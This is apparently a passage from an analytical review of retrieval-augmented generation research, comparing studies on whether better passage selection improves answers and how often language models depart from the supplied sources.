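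Mathur and colleagues write that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident errors when the right document was missing. They describe cases but don't count them, so we don't know how common this is. If it is common, the faithfulness rate for wrong passages falls as the selector improves. If this rate fell from 0.80 to 0.60 in the opening calculation while s rose from 0.6 to 0.9, overall faithfulness would rise by 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.6.

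### A medical assistant for midwives

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested the selector and the generator of one system in unusual detail. The system is a research prototype that answers medical questions for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar and runs offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the top three to Gemma 4 E4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters.

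Ren tested the system on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya. Each case has an expert answer with a list of key facts, and *key-fact recall* is the share of those facts that the system's answer includes, with half credit for partial mentions. A language model scored the answers. The table compares an older retriever, a newer one and no retrieval. It covers the generator's original prompt and a revised one that told the model to give concrete first steps before advising a referral.

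| Retrieval | Share of the passages that were relevant | Key-fact recall, original prompt | Key-fact recall, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Older retriever (Gecko) | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| Newer retriever (EmbeddingGemma) | 0.396 | 0.126 | 0.279 |

The newer retriever found considerably more relevant passages, but key-fact recall hardly changed. Recall with the newer retriever and the original prompt was 0.126 in one run and 0.139 in a second, so both differences between the retrievers are within the normal variation between runs. Answers without retrieval contained the most key facts under both prompts.

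A response can have low key-fact recall without being unfaithful. With the original prompt, the model deflected in about a third of cases, telling the nurse to see a doctor instead of explaining what to do. Deflections contain few or no key facts but, like abstentions, they aren't unfaithful. The revised prompt reduced deflections to 3% and more than doubled key-fact recall with retrieval. The three setups still ranked in the same order, so deflection can't be the main reason the better retriever didn't help.

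Ren concludes that retrieval on the device is essentially solved and that the generator is the weak point. The results on the Kenyan cases don't fully support the claim about retrieval. On a separate retrieval benchmark, 78% of the newer retriever's passages were relevant, but on the Kenyan cases only 40% were, or about 1.2 of the three passages per case. Ren points out that the guidelines contain a relevant passage for 96.5% of these cases, but that figure comes from pooling the top 20 passages from seven retrievers, while the generator receives three passages from one. The experiment shows that improving selection from poor to mediocre made no difference to the answers, but it doesn't show what good selection would do.

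A second experiment, with rerankers, has a similar limit. Ren trained two rerankers on 158,993 scored question-passage pairs. On the benchmark, they raised the share of relevant passages from 49% to between 72% and 79%, but on the Kenyan cases the share was only 24% to 28%, about the same as without a reranker. The generator wasn't getting better passages there, so key-fact recall unsurprisingly didn't improve.

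For individual questions, the choice of passage could matter a great deal. Ren described the same pregnant patient to the system in two ways, once with "severe nausea" and once with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. For "severe nausea", the retriever found a passage that listed treatments, and the answer named specific drugs and tests. For the medical term, the retriever found a definition, a more general passage about treatment, and an exercise in which students had to find out what the treatment is. That answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

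The second answer is vague, but most of it follows the passages. It repeats the general passage's mention of prednisolone for patients who have lost a lot of weight, but wrongly cites the student exercise as the source.

Passages can matter this much for individual questions and still leave the average unchanged if they improve some answers and worsen others. Ren tested this on 300 cases with Gemma 3n, another small model. Choosing the better of two answers for each case, one written with retrieval and one without, would have raised key-fact recall from 0.297 to 0.354. Part of this gain comes from taking the better of two runs that vary by chance. The retriever's similarity score was no better than chance at predicting which cases retrieval would help.

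#### Gold passages and two estimates of error

To measure faithfulness without selection errors, Ren gave Gemma 4, Gemma 3n and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B up to three highly rated guideline passages for each of 2,989 questions. The test used the original prompt, the revised prompt, and a longer version that added a structure for the consultation.

| Generator and prompt | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Unfaithful answers, main estimate | Unfaithful answers, adjusted estimate |
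|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 51 | 28 | 2.64% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4, revised | 44 | 55 | 3.31% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 4, longer | 48 | 58 | 3.55% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 91 | 96 | 6.26% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3n, revised | 88 | 105 | 6.46% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 3n, longer | 88 | 113 | 6.72% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, original | 16 | 59 | 2.51% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, revised | 21 | 90 | 3.71% | 83.7% |
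| Qwen3.5-397B, longer | 7 | 22 | 0.97% | 96.0% |

For the main estimate, a trained detector flagged suspicious answers and GPT-5 sorted the flags into categories. Ren counted contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful, but not omissions or refusals. By this estimate, the choice between the two small models matters more than the prompt. Gemma 3n was about twice as likely as Gemma 4 to depart from its passages, even though the two are similar in size. With the revised prompt, Gemma 4's flagged refusals fell from 27 to 7, but its unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

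The main estimate counts an answer as faithful if the detector didn't flag it. To correct for missed errors, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers for each row and scaled up the results. The adjusted estimate is far higher. In the last row it rises from 0.97% to 96.0%, because GPT-5 found errors in roughly 48 of the 50 answers. Chance can't explain a gap that large, even with a sample of only 50.

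Ren rejects the adjusted estimate because it seems to measure answer length. Qwen wrote the longest answers, and GPT-5 penalized medically sound detail that wasn't in the three passages. But Ren's definition of unsupported additions includes such detail. The adjusted figures are too rough to use as error rates, particularly for comparing models whose answers differ in length. Still, they suggest that the detector missed many additions, so the main estimate, from about 1% to 6.7%, is better read as a minimum.

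The comparison between the small models also becomes less certain. Ren writes that Gemma 3n is less faithful than Gemma 4 under every prompt by either estimate, but with the longer prompt, the adjusted estimate is 53.9% for Gemma 4 and 47.2% for Gemma 3n.

Even highly rated passages can make a faithful answer difficult if they contradict each other. Ren found such contradictions in 16 of the flagged cases. One guideline document put the start of active labour at a cervical dilation of 4 cm and another at 5 cm, so an answer that followed either one contradicted the other.

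### The case for retrieval as the bottleneck

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Ren. The study used questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. With ten retrieved chunks, the retriever found at least one needed fact for 82% of 2,255 questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. A generator can't give a fully supported answer if part of the evidence is missing.

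They then tested three generators on 50 of the questions and varied the number of chunks. The table gives the results for GPT-5. In the last row, the model received every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others. The last column counts only answers that are correct and cite every supplied line that the dataset marks as evidence.

| Text supplied to GPT-5 | Questions with all needed facts supplied | Correct answers | Correct answers with complete citations |
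|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chunks | 14% | 58% | 34% |
| 10 chunks | 28% | 60% | 26% |
| 50 chunks | 58% | 72% | 20% |
| 200 chunks | 90% | 76% | 22% |
| All the needed articles and 20 others | 100% | 86% | 28% |

Correct answers became much more common as the generators received more of the evidence. The other two generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also improved, from 48% and 44% of questions answered correctly with ten chunks to 82% and 78% with all the needed articles.

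The comparison with the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the selector, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. For the other rows, the retriever had to search all 609 articles, while for the last row the researchers had already narrowed them down. Adding chunks also makes the input longer, which can itself cause errors.

A further experiment avoids both problems. Banerjee and colleagues used questions about research papers that each identified the paper only by a short cue, such as an author's name or a few words from the title. The retriever searched paragraphs from about 280 papers, and most paragraphs didn't mention their paper's title. The researchers added the title to each paragraph in the search index but gave the generator the text in the same form as before. The retriever then found all the evidence for 61.0% of the questions, up from 43.5%.

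Answers improved for all five generators. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average score on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, and three other models gained 0.10 to 0.13. The weakest model, a version of Nemotron, gained only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. This is strong evidence that better source selection can improve answers without a change of generator.

However, the improvement was in correctness, and part of it came from fewer abstentions. After the change, the share of answerable questions that the five models declined to answer fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. Replacing abstentions with answers can raise correctness without making responses more faithful.

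The citation results don't show a benefit from better selection either. When GPT-5 received 200 chunks instead of 4, the share of its answers that were both correct and completely cited fell from 34% to 22%. The 34% is probably too high. It exceeds the 14% of questions for which the retriever found every fact, presumably because the test skips missing facts, which have no line to cite. But even with all the needed articles supplied, only 28% of GPT-5's answers and 8% of Sonnet 4.5's were both correct and completely cited.

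These percentages understate faithfulness, because a fully supported answer can fail the test by citing only one of two necessary lines. But they do show that models often don't identify all the evidence for a correct answer, even when they have been given it.

### When better selection helps

Much of the disagreement between Ren and Banerjee and colleagues comes from differences between the kinds of questions they used. A generator can't usually guess which evaluation method a particular research paper used, so it needs the right paragraph. The Kenyan cases call for general medical knowledge, much of which the model already has, and three guideline excerpts may be less useful than that knowledge. The results on the policy questions support the same explanation. GPT-5.4 reached an accuracy of 0.777 without retrieved documents, while Mathur and colleagues got no more than 0.605 from their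 small generator with retrieval.

Whether responses improve also depends on what is measured. Better selection most clearly increases the number of correct answers, which depend heavily on having the right passage. Where researchers scored faithfulness, as in the biomedical comparison, the retrieval method made almost no difference. We would expect both results from the opening calculation. A company that measures only correct answers could therefore conclude that a new retriever had fixed its system when the rate of unsupported claims had stayed the same.

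A generator's size has two opposing effects on how much it gains from better selection. Stronger models seem to make better use of good passages, which would explain why the weakest generator gained least when Banerjee and colleagues improved the search index. But larger models can also answer more questions without the passages. In Ren's tests on a set of general health questions, adding retrieved passages lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 0.01 and a 33-billion-parameter model's by 0.10. A larger generator is therefore likely to benefit more from better selection on questions about a company's internal documents, and less on questions its training already covered.

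## How often do generators depart from the right passage when they are given it?

In published tests, generators depart from the right passage in about 3% to a quarter or more of responses, depending on the task, the model and what counts as an error. In the tests below, researchers either gave the generator the right text directly or separated out the cases in which it received that text. Most of the figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

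### Summaries

A model writing a summary doesn't have to choose a source, because it receives the whole article and only has to restate it. In November 2025, Vectara relaunched its leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from news stories to reference manuals for electronic devices. Vectara instructs each model to use only the information in the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Its trained detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as unfaithful. Refusals don't count towards the rate of unfaithful summaries, so Vectara's main ranking includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

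Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Evidently, more capable models don't always write more faithful summaries. One possible reason is that models trained to reason at length add more conclusions of their own, which the prompt forbids. Some of those conclusions may follow from the article, and whether they count as errors depends on the detector.

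Rates were higher for longer articles and for more technical ones. They were also much higher than on the leaderboard's previous set of 1,000 articles, but the new articles are harder, so the increase doesn't mean the models became less faithful.

With so many articles, chance can't explain a gap between 3.3% and 13.6%, but the detector's errors might explain part of it. If HHEM wrongly flags 3% of faithful summaries, a model that is always faithful will still have a rate of 3%. The HHEM rates are therefore more useful for spotting large differences between models than for estimating how often a given model is unfaithful. Limitations in existing detectors led Tamber and colleagues to build a second Vectara leaderboard, scored by a language-model judge. For comparison, Ren's minimum estimates for medical answers written from highly rated passages were between 1% and 6.7%.

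### Questions with and without sufficient context

In question answering, the supplied text may not contain the whole answer. Joren and colleagues used their definition of sufficient context to separate the errors a generator makes when the text is sufficient from those it makes when the text is insufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled about 1,450 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. The model is prompted to list the smaller questions that the main question depends on, answer each one from the text, and then give a verdict. The prompt includes one worked example, in which the question is when the publisher of a railway safety booklet by Roald Dahl ceased to exist. The context is sufficient because it names the publisher, the British Railways Board, and gives 2001 as the year the board closed.

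The rater matched the human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, and on 87% without the worked example. Checking whether the known answer appears in the text matched 81%, but that method only works if the answer is known in advance.

Joren and colleagues then applied the rater to three datasets:

- FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that change over time, with web pages that people chose to support the answers. The context was sufficient for 77% of the questions.
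- Musique's questions each require two to four facts, and the dataset supplies 20 text snippets for each question. The context was sufficient for 45% of a sample of 500.
- HotpotQA's questions often require two facts. The researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 500 questions, and the context was sufficient for about 44%.

A second language model sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with sufficient context and then with insufficient context.

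| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Even with sufficient context, the three large models failed to correctly answer 11% to 33% of the questions. Some of these failures were abstentions, but wrong answers were usually more common. Gemma, a much smaller model, failed on about three quarters of the FreshQA and Musique questions. It did far better on HotpotQA, which Joren and colleagues attribute to the shorter contexts.

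The 115 cases with human labels give a more exact breakdown. The context was sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
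| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Joren and colleagues conclude that large models do well when the context is sufficient but often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when it is not, and that small models make errors in both situations. The human-labelled cases only partly support this. With insufficient context, all five models abstained more often than they answered wrongly. Gemini 1.5 Flash was wrong about half as often as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers was almost the same whether or not the context was sufficient. Wrong answers were a more serious problem on the three larger datasets, especially for questions that require several facts.

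#### Fewer abstentions

The large models abstained less often when they were given context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that models become more confident when given any context, even if it doesn't answer the question.

A model should answer when the text allows it to, so a fall in abstentions isn't a fault in itself. Gemini's 100% abstention rate is from FreshQA, where 77% of the contexts were sufficient. An ideal model that answered only from the text would have abstained on the other 23%, which is close to Gemini's 18.6% if that figure comes from the same dataset. Claude's 52% abstention rate is doubtful because, by the accuracy results above, it answered about 51% to 64% of the questions in each dataset correctly.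 Together, the two rates would exceed 100% before counting any wrong answers. Splitting the results by whether the context was sufficient gives better evidence that models answer when they shouldn't.

#### Wrong answers and unfaithful answers

The study scores whether an answer matches the dataset's answer, not whether the context supports it. When the context and the dataset disagree, a faithful answer is marked wrong, and an unfaithful answer recalled from memory can be marked correct. Joren and colleagues found that such conflicts explained some of the answers marked wrong despite sufficient context. In other cases, the model failed to combine facts that were all in the context, and many errors had no clear cause.

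When the context is insufficient, scoring by correctness hides a great deal of unfaithfulness. GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the Musique questions with insufficient context. Since these made up 55.4% of the questions, about a third of all its Musique responses were correct answers that the context didn't fully support. Some may have been lucky guesses, as when a question asks which of two bands has more members. In others, the model supplied a missing step from parametric knowledge. For example, one question asked for the part that an actress in a film had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, but the context listed the film's actresses without giving that part. A few of these answers may have been faithful, because the rater sometimes makes mistakes, particularly when the evidence requires a long chain of reasoning.

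*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports results on 204 questions, each asking about a figure that the target document doesn't contain. The document is placed within a very long input, and the test measures how well a model resists inventing evidence for the figure. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. The best models of 2026 rarely invent evidence on these questions, though leading models still differ widely. Because the test covers only missing figures, it doesn't show how closely these models follow a document that does contain the answer.

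### Later turns of a conversation

Conversation is harder than answering a single question, because the model has to interpret each new question in light of the earlier ones. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) tested this with 110 conversations about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government services and cloud software. Trained annotators talked to a live RAG system and corrected its choice of passages and its reply at each turn. This produced 842 test cases, each with a question, the conversation so far, the approved passages and the corrected reply.

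In the condition most relevant here, nine models from 2024 received the approved passages, or no passages if the question was unanswerable. Their instructions were to give a grounded reply of under 150 words, and to say they lacked the information if the documents contained no answer.

A language-model judge scored the share of each reply's claims that the passages supported. Katsis and colleagues adjusted these scores for abstention. A reply scores 0 if it declines an answerable question or attempts an unanswerable one, and 1 if it declines an unanswerable one. The table gives the average score for the human-corrected replies and five of the models.

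| Source of the reply | First turn | Later turns | Answerable | Partly answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-corrected | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Command-R+ | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

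On answerable questions, the best models came within 0.06 of the human-corrected replies. After the first turn, the models' scores fell much further than those of the human-corrected replies. Unanswerable questions can't explain this, because they made up about 7% of the questions on both first and later turns. Partly answerable questions may have been more common in later turns, which would explain some of the drop.

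Even the human-corrected replies score below 1, and one example may show why. A user asks how many films the comic-book character Doctor Strange appears in. The passages name several films and mention a sequel that was still untitled when the text was written. GPT-4o gave the sequel's eventual title, *Avengers: Endgame*, and added *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, noting that the documents didn't specify it. Both additions are true, but neither title is in the passages. Qwen 2.5 counted a film in which, according to the passage, another character only mentions him. The human-corrected reply also wrongly lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* as one of his films, although the passage is describing his appearances in comics.

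The models did worst on the 55 unanswerable questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B declined to answer only about a fifth of them, and Mixtral 8x22B declined none, despite the explicit instruction. Llama 3.1 8B did better here partly because it abstained too often overall. This also lowered its scores on answerable questions, so its score of 0.59 doesn't mean that 41% of its claims lacked support.

Adding irrelevant passages did not visibly lower these scores. On 426 of the cases, the researchers added retrieved passages to the approved ones to make five in total, and none of the nine models scored lower for faithfulness. GPT-4o stayed at 0.69, though its score fell to 0.65 when it received only retrieved passages. Extra passages give the judge more text that could support a reply, which may hide some of the generator's errors. Other measures, which compared the replies with the human-corrected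 ones, mostly declined as the passages got noisier.

Human raters also found faithfulness to be a weak point. Three annotators rated each reply in 20 of the conversations on a scale from 1 to 4. On questions that were at least partly answerable, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both averaged 3.5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.8 for the human-corrected replies. Both models scored 3.7 for completeness and at least 3.8 for relevance and naturalness. A reply that departs from its source might therefore still seem relevant and natural to a reader.

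### Separate skills

*LIT-RAGBench* breaks the generator's task into skills. Itai and colleagues wrote 54 answerable questions that require a model to combine documents, reason over several steps or do arithmetic, match differently worded terms, or read tables. Most require two of these skills. Another 60 questions test abstention, usually by removing the evidence and leaving only passages on similar topics. The model receives the passages in random order, and GPT-4.1 judges whether its answer matches the correct one. Every question has a Japanese and an English version.

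None of the 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached 90% overall. GPT-5 came first, with 87.2% in both languages. On the answerable questions in English, it averaged 82.8% across the four skills, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 39.6%. With only 54 questions, one answer changes a score by almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Wrong answers should be counted separately from other failures, as Claude Sonnet 4's results show. It was the best of the 15 models at abstaining when it should, scoring 96.7% in English. But it also abstained on 37% of the answerable English questions, which accounts for nearly all of its failures on them. Its average across the four skills was 65.0%, yet it seldom made a claim that the documents didn't support. GPT-5 abstained on 9% of the answerable questions, and these made up about half of its failures. A company that chose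 between them on accuracy alone would pick GPT-5, even if it cared more about avoiding false statements than about answering every question.

Some of the remaining failures are also faithful to the source. When a question asked for a data limit in gigabytes, some models copied "500 MB" from the source instead of converting it to 0.5 GB. The judge marked this wrong, although the source supports it. But in a comparison of meeting-room prices, a model gave one company's basic fee and left out the notes that changed it, so the source doesn't support the stated price.

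### Length and the unit of counting

Some tests count responses with at least one error, and others count individual claims. The two can give very different figures for the same model. Suppose that each claim a generator makes has a 0.5% chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others. The chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Claims in the response | Chance of at least one unfaithful claim |
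|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 3.4% |
| 30 | 14.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% |

The rates in the rows for 7 and 30 claims are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro on Vectara's leaderboard. A model that wrote summaries four times as long could therefore have four times the rate, even with the same error rate per claim. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can check how much of a gap between models might come from length.

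Real errors aren't independent. If a model misreads one date and then bases three more claims on it, all four errors are in the same response, so fewer responses contain errors than the formula predicts. But longer responses still give a model more chances to make an error, so a low error rate on one-sentence answers is a poor guide to how often a two-page report from the same model will contain an unsupported claim.

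How often a model departs from the passage also depends on the kind of writing requested. A model has less room to add material when a question has one definite answer than when the request is open. Asked to "tell me about the lighthouse", it may mention visitors, storms and shipwrecks. Even a request for a number can produce a list, as the film question in *MTRAG* did, and each entry adds a chance of error.

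## How does a model's own knowledge get into a response that should follow the source?

The passage and the model's parametric knowledge both influence every word of a response, and the output does not show which had more influence on a given word.

### How the two sources combine

Nearly all current generators are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to it in two steps. First, *attention heads* add information from earlier tokens, including those of the passage. Then a *feed-forward layer* adds information based on the current vector and what the layer learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

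Because the layers only add to the vector, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write each score as a sum (leaving aside a final rescaling):

score = contributions of the attention heads + contributions of the feed-forward layers + contribution of the latest token

Suppose a generator has the Harwick passage and has written "It was built in 1884, and it is". The passage favours "31", the height in metres, but the model's weights favour "open" because descriptions of lighthouses often mention visits. The scores below are invented, and we assume that no other word is likely and that the latest token contributes nothing.

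| Next word | Attention heads | Feed-forward layers | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "31" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 45% |
| "open" | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 55% |

Only the total affects which word the model chooses. If the passage had mentioned visitors, "open" might have got 3.2 from the attention heads and 0.5 from the feed-forward layers, with the same total and the same probability. The reply would then be faithful, even though its words would be exactly the same.

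In real models, these roles are less separate. Attention heads also use information from the question and the reply so far, and feed-forward layers process whatever information attention brings in. The passage itself can even lead to the addition, since its word "lighthouse" makes "open to visitors" likely.

### Conflict, silence and agreement

The effect of parametric knowledge depends on how it relates to the passage. In a *knowledge conflict*, the two support different answers. For example, the training data may have included a shop's old returns policy, which allowed 30 days, while the passage contains the current policy, which allows 14. If the model writes 30, it contradicts its source.

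The passage can also leave out something the model is likely to say, as with the visitors. Nothing in the passage then contradicts the model's own knowledge, and there is no alternative answer in it that could make "open" less likely. The model usually adds a claim that the passage doesn't support.

If the shop still allows 30 days, the passage and the model's memory agree, so a reader can't tell whether the model relied on memory, as in the earlier Berlin example. A high faithfulness score on familiar material is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a source that contradicts its memory.

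### Testing models with altered passages

To create such surprises, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, gave 18 models 4,900 problems of three kinds:

- **Unanswerable contexts (2,400 problems).** GPT-4o edited passages from ten existing datasets to remove the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives these figures only for 2015. The right response is "unknown".
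- **Inconsistent contexts (1,500 problems).** The model receives the original passage and an edited version that supports a different answer. In one case, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other. The right response is "conflict".
- **Counterfactual contexts (1,000 problems).** GPT-4o wrote a text supporting a wrong answer to a school science question. For example, a text claims that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats. The response counts as right if it follows the text.

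The prompts instructed the models to use only the context. For the first two kinds, they also specified when to write "unknown" or "conflict". The table shows the share of correct responses for ten of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.3% | 27.1% |
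| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Command R (35B) | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably more faithful. Within a family, the larger model usually did better on unanswerable contexts, but Command R+ did no better than Command R, which is a third of its size. Scores often differed more between families than within them. Gemma 2 9B beat Llama 3.1 70B on unanswerable contexts but trailed it by 29 points on inconsistent ones. Some of the lowest scores are partly due to which phrases counted as "unknown". Phi-3 medium's score on unanswerable contexts rises from 7.4% to 25.3% if other phrases with that meaning also count.

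The counterfactual problems test knowledge conflicts most directly. Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly from its own knowledge. When it received the false texts, only 47.5% of its answers matched what they supported, compared with 95% for people on a sample of the problems.

Models don't always fall back on their own knowledge. When given only the edited passage from an inconsistent pair, most gave its false answer about as often as they gave the true answer when given the original. Command R scored 88% on the edited passages and 81% on the originals. Many of these edits change details, such as a fictional tiger's name, that a model probably knows less well than the reason wood floats. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the stronger a model's own knowledge is, the less likely the model is to follow a passage that contradicts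 it.

Later results for small models don't show steady progress. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, gave exactly the expected answer to 53.1% of its *FaithEval* questions, while Qwen3-8B, from 2025, did so for 23.8%. On a more lenient word-overlap score, Llama got 66.9 and Qwen 55.5. On another test, in which each passage contains several altered facts, Qwen scored 50.2% and Llama 22.5%. The *HALC-Bench* results suggest that the best models of 2026 handle silent passages much better than the models in the table, but that test contains no counterfactual passages.

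### Answering with and without the evidence

Another way to tell whether an answer came from the source or from the model's own knowledge is to ask the same question under different rules. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets, and retrieved five chunks of text for each. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B then answered every facet in three modes. In strict mode, they could use only the retrieved text and had to decline if it didn't support an answer. In mixed mode, they could add their own knowledge, and in the last mode they had no retrieved text.

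The researchers label a facet "overridden" if strict mode fails and either of the other modes succeeds. This happened for 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA, the Wikipedia dataset. They report that retrieval found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively, and conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than retrievers fail to find it.

The labels don't support that conclusion. In the paper's example of an override, the question is about an Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl who later won the Heisman Trophy, American college football's main individual award. The model declined to answer in strict mode and correctly named Billy Vessels in the other two modes. But the paper also describes the retrieved evidence for one of the two facets as insufficient and reports a support score of zero for the other. Declining was probably the right response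 in strict mode, and the model had little or no evidence to override. Similarly, a model would count as overriding a passage that doesn't mention visitors if, when asked whether the Harwick lighthouse is open, it declined to answer in strict mode and correctly answered "yes" from memory in mixed mode.

The "retrieval failure" label is also suspect. All three models used the same facets and retriever, so the share of facets with no relevant evidence should be the same for each. On the medical questions, it was 20.6% for Gemini and at most 0.2% for the other two. The label evidently depends on each model's response as well as what the retriever finds.

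The override figures are better read as the share of facets that a model could answer from memory but not from the passages. They include both facets where the passages contradict the model's memory and facets the passages don't address, and the second kind may well account for most of the total.

### What happens inside the model

Sun and colleagues tried to measure separately how much a model uses the context and how much it uses its own knowledge. They used Llama 2 7B and labelled responses from *RAGTruth*. Their context score takes the 10% of context tokens that an attention head weights most heavily and measures how similar their vectors are to the vector of a word in the response. Their memory score converts the response word's vector into word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer, and measures how much the layer changed those probabilities.

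Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones. The heads most strongly linked to faithfulness tended to be *copying heads*, whose weights make a token more likely to appear in the output when the head attends to it in the input. In the later feed-forward layers, memory scores were higher in unfaithful responses. These results are all correlations, so they don't establish what caused the unfaithful responses.

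To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. For comparison, they did the same to similar components nearby. Interfering with the chosen components had a much larger effect on the probability of known faithful responses, so the copying heads and late feed-forward layers influence whether the model produces a faithful response. However, a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, so the experiment doesn't show that these layers cause ordinary errors. Better evidence for that comes from a gentler intervention, which strengthened copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers when an error seemed likely. GPT-4o more often judged the resulting responses truthful.

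A model can attend to the right part of a passage and still give an unfaithful response. In 77.5% of the unfaithful cases checked, the part of the passage that received the most attention contained the information needed to spot the error. Sun and colleagues infer that the model usually loses this information later.

#### Doubts about the measurements

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. *RAGTruth* combines three tasks, and Llama 2 7B was unfaithful in 86% of its descriptions of businesses from structured records, but in about half of its answers and summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests a "detector" that flags every business description and nothing else. It ranked an unfaithful response as more suspicious than a faithful one 71% of the time. The *ReDeEP* detector,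 which combines the context and memory scores, did so 73% to 75% of the time.

On the business descriptions alone, one version of *ReDeEP* scored 40%, worse than guessing. It also fell to chance on a second dataset when Dubanowska and colleagues kept the settings chosen for *RAGTruth*. Sun and colleagues pooled the three tasks when they compared attention heads, so part of the difference they found may also be a difference between tasks. *LUMINA* (2025) adds that nobody had checked whether such scores measure the use of context and memory.

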